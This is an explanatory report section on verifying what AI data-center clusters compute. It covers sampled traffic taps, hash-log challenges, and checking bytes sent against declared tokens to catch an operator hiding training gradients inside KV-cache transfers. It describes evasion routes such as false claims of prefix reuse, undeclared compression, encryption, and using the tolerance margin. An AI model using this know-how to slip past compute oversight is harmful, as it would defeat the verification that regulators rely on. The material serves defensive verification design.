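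Recording all traffic between pods is impractical. Baker and colleagues calculate that a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The 72-GPU prefill pod for DeepSeek-R1 would fill one every 21 seconds, or about 4,000 a day. Cankaya proposes recording a sample instead, using splitters on every link out of a 256-GPU unit and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording hardware. Recording 0.01% of the unit's maximum traffic would cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's price.

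A small sample can still be strong evidence, because the keys and values in a cache depend on all the text that came before. The inspector can have the declared prompt processed again in the secure facility and compare the result with the recorded piece of cache. Gradients disguised as a cache transfer would fail this test, even if their size, timing and direction were right. Cankaya suggests labelling every transfer with the job, the type of data, the layer and the token position, so that the right computation is easy to find. The operator writes the labels, but a false one would cause a mismatch.

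Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, work out how many challenges a log of hashes needs. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With 3,200 challenges, the inspector has a 96% chance of finding a problem when one record in a thousand is false. The number of challenges needed does not depend on the total volume of traffic.

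Exactly reproducing a cache is difficult in practice because small differences in how the hardware orders its arithmetic can change the last digits, which produces a completely different hash. According to Cankaya, the taps could store the sampled data itself so that the facility can accept close matches. Alternatively, the operator could record the software and batch conditions in enough detail to repeat the computation bit for bit, which he considers more speculative. Baker and colleagues describe the broader problem of establishing from tapped data that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared, which is still unsolved.

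The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed hashes only the traffic that enters or leaves the data center, so it would miss ordinary cache transfers. It would record them if prefill ran at another site, and the operator would then have to store much more data. At 13 Gbit/s, the average rate in Moonshot AI's case study, the caches from 32 GPUs come to about 140 terabytes a day.

### Checking measured bytes against declared tokens

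An inspector could also compare how many bytes prefill machines send with how many their declared requests should produce. This check is an inference from the cache formulas. Cankaya and colleagues mention but do not describe "throughput accounting" as a complement to their device.

expected bytes = requests × fixed cache size + tokens sent × cache bytes per token

DeepSeek-R1's cache has no fixed part, so its size is proportional to the number of tokens. An eight-GPU server that handles 73,700 input tokens per second and sends the full cache for all of them should send about 18.6 terabytes an hour. The inspector would not have to trust the operator's token count, because a hashed log at the edge of the data center would cover the prompts. Separate counters on the internal network would measure the bytes sent, so a cheating operator would have to make two independent records agree.

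For some models, the inspector needs the number of requests as well as the total number of tokens to calculate how many bytes of cache to expect. Part of the cache of Moonshot AI's internal model has a fixed size, so short prompts produce more bytes per token than long ones. A fixed 174 MiB per request plus 17 kilobytes per token reproduces the four cache sizes published in *Prefill-as-a-Service* to within about 1%, so the check can be precise with both counts.

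Prefix reuse is a larger source of uncertainty. With DeepSeek-R1, a call with 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new ones sends 8.4 gigabytes if the decode machine lacks the history and 61 megabytes if it already has it. An operator could claim that the full cache moved, send only the new part, and use the remaining 8.3 gigabytes for something else. The inspector could catch this by using the router's log to work out which decode machine should still have held the history. The operator would have to separately declare transfers that don't belong to any current request, such as those in *Prefill-as-a-Service*, where the cache manager moves stored caches between machines to relieve overloaded ones.

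Compression changes the expected total too. An operator who declared a 16-bit cache but sent an 8-bit one would free half the declared volume for other data. Inspecting a sampled transfer would reveal the actual format. If the software compresses each cache by a different amount depending on its contents, the formula gives only an upper limit.

Encryption hardly affects the byte count, but it prevents the inspector from checking what the bytes contain. In most systems the operator holds the keys and can release them to the secure facility later. The operator cannot do this if the keys exist only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that even the machine's owner cannot read. According to Cankaya, most frontier AI computing runs on internal networks without encryption, though NVIDIA plans to extend such protection across its processors and the links between them.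 Baker and colleagues suggest turning the protection off in regular operation if the hardware does not allow limited disclosure of the keys.

Headers and repeated packets also add to the count, so the inspector has to accept some discrepancy. For the 72-GPU pod, even a 5% tolerance amounts to 8.4 terabytes an hour. That is enough to send the gradients of DeepSeek-R1 six times, or about once every 60 training steps of ten seconds, and low-communication training can work with less.

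Incoming traffic is a better test. If the prefill pod receives only text, its 663,000 tokens per second come to less than 10 gigabytes an hour. A single set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1 would be about 140 times that hourly total, which would be noticeable under almost any tolerance. This advantage disappears if the pod also fetches stored prefixes from elsewhere, because large incoming transfers are then normal.

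The accounting records are sensitive because request lengths and token counts can reveal how much business a service does, and bytes per token reveal something about the model's design. Daily totals would disclose less but make cheating easier to hide. Hashes can also leak information, because an inspector who guesses the original data can confirm the guess by hashing it. Cankaya proposes dividing the data into pieces that are too hard to guess. He also proposes giving the operator a passive copy of everything the taps send to the inspector, so the operator can check that only hashes leave the building.
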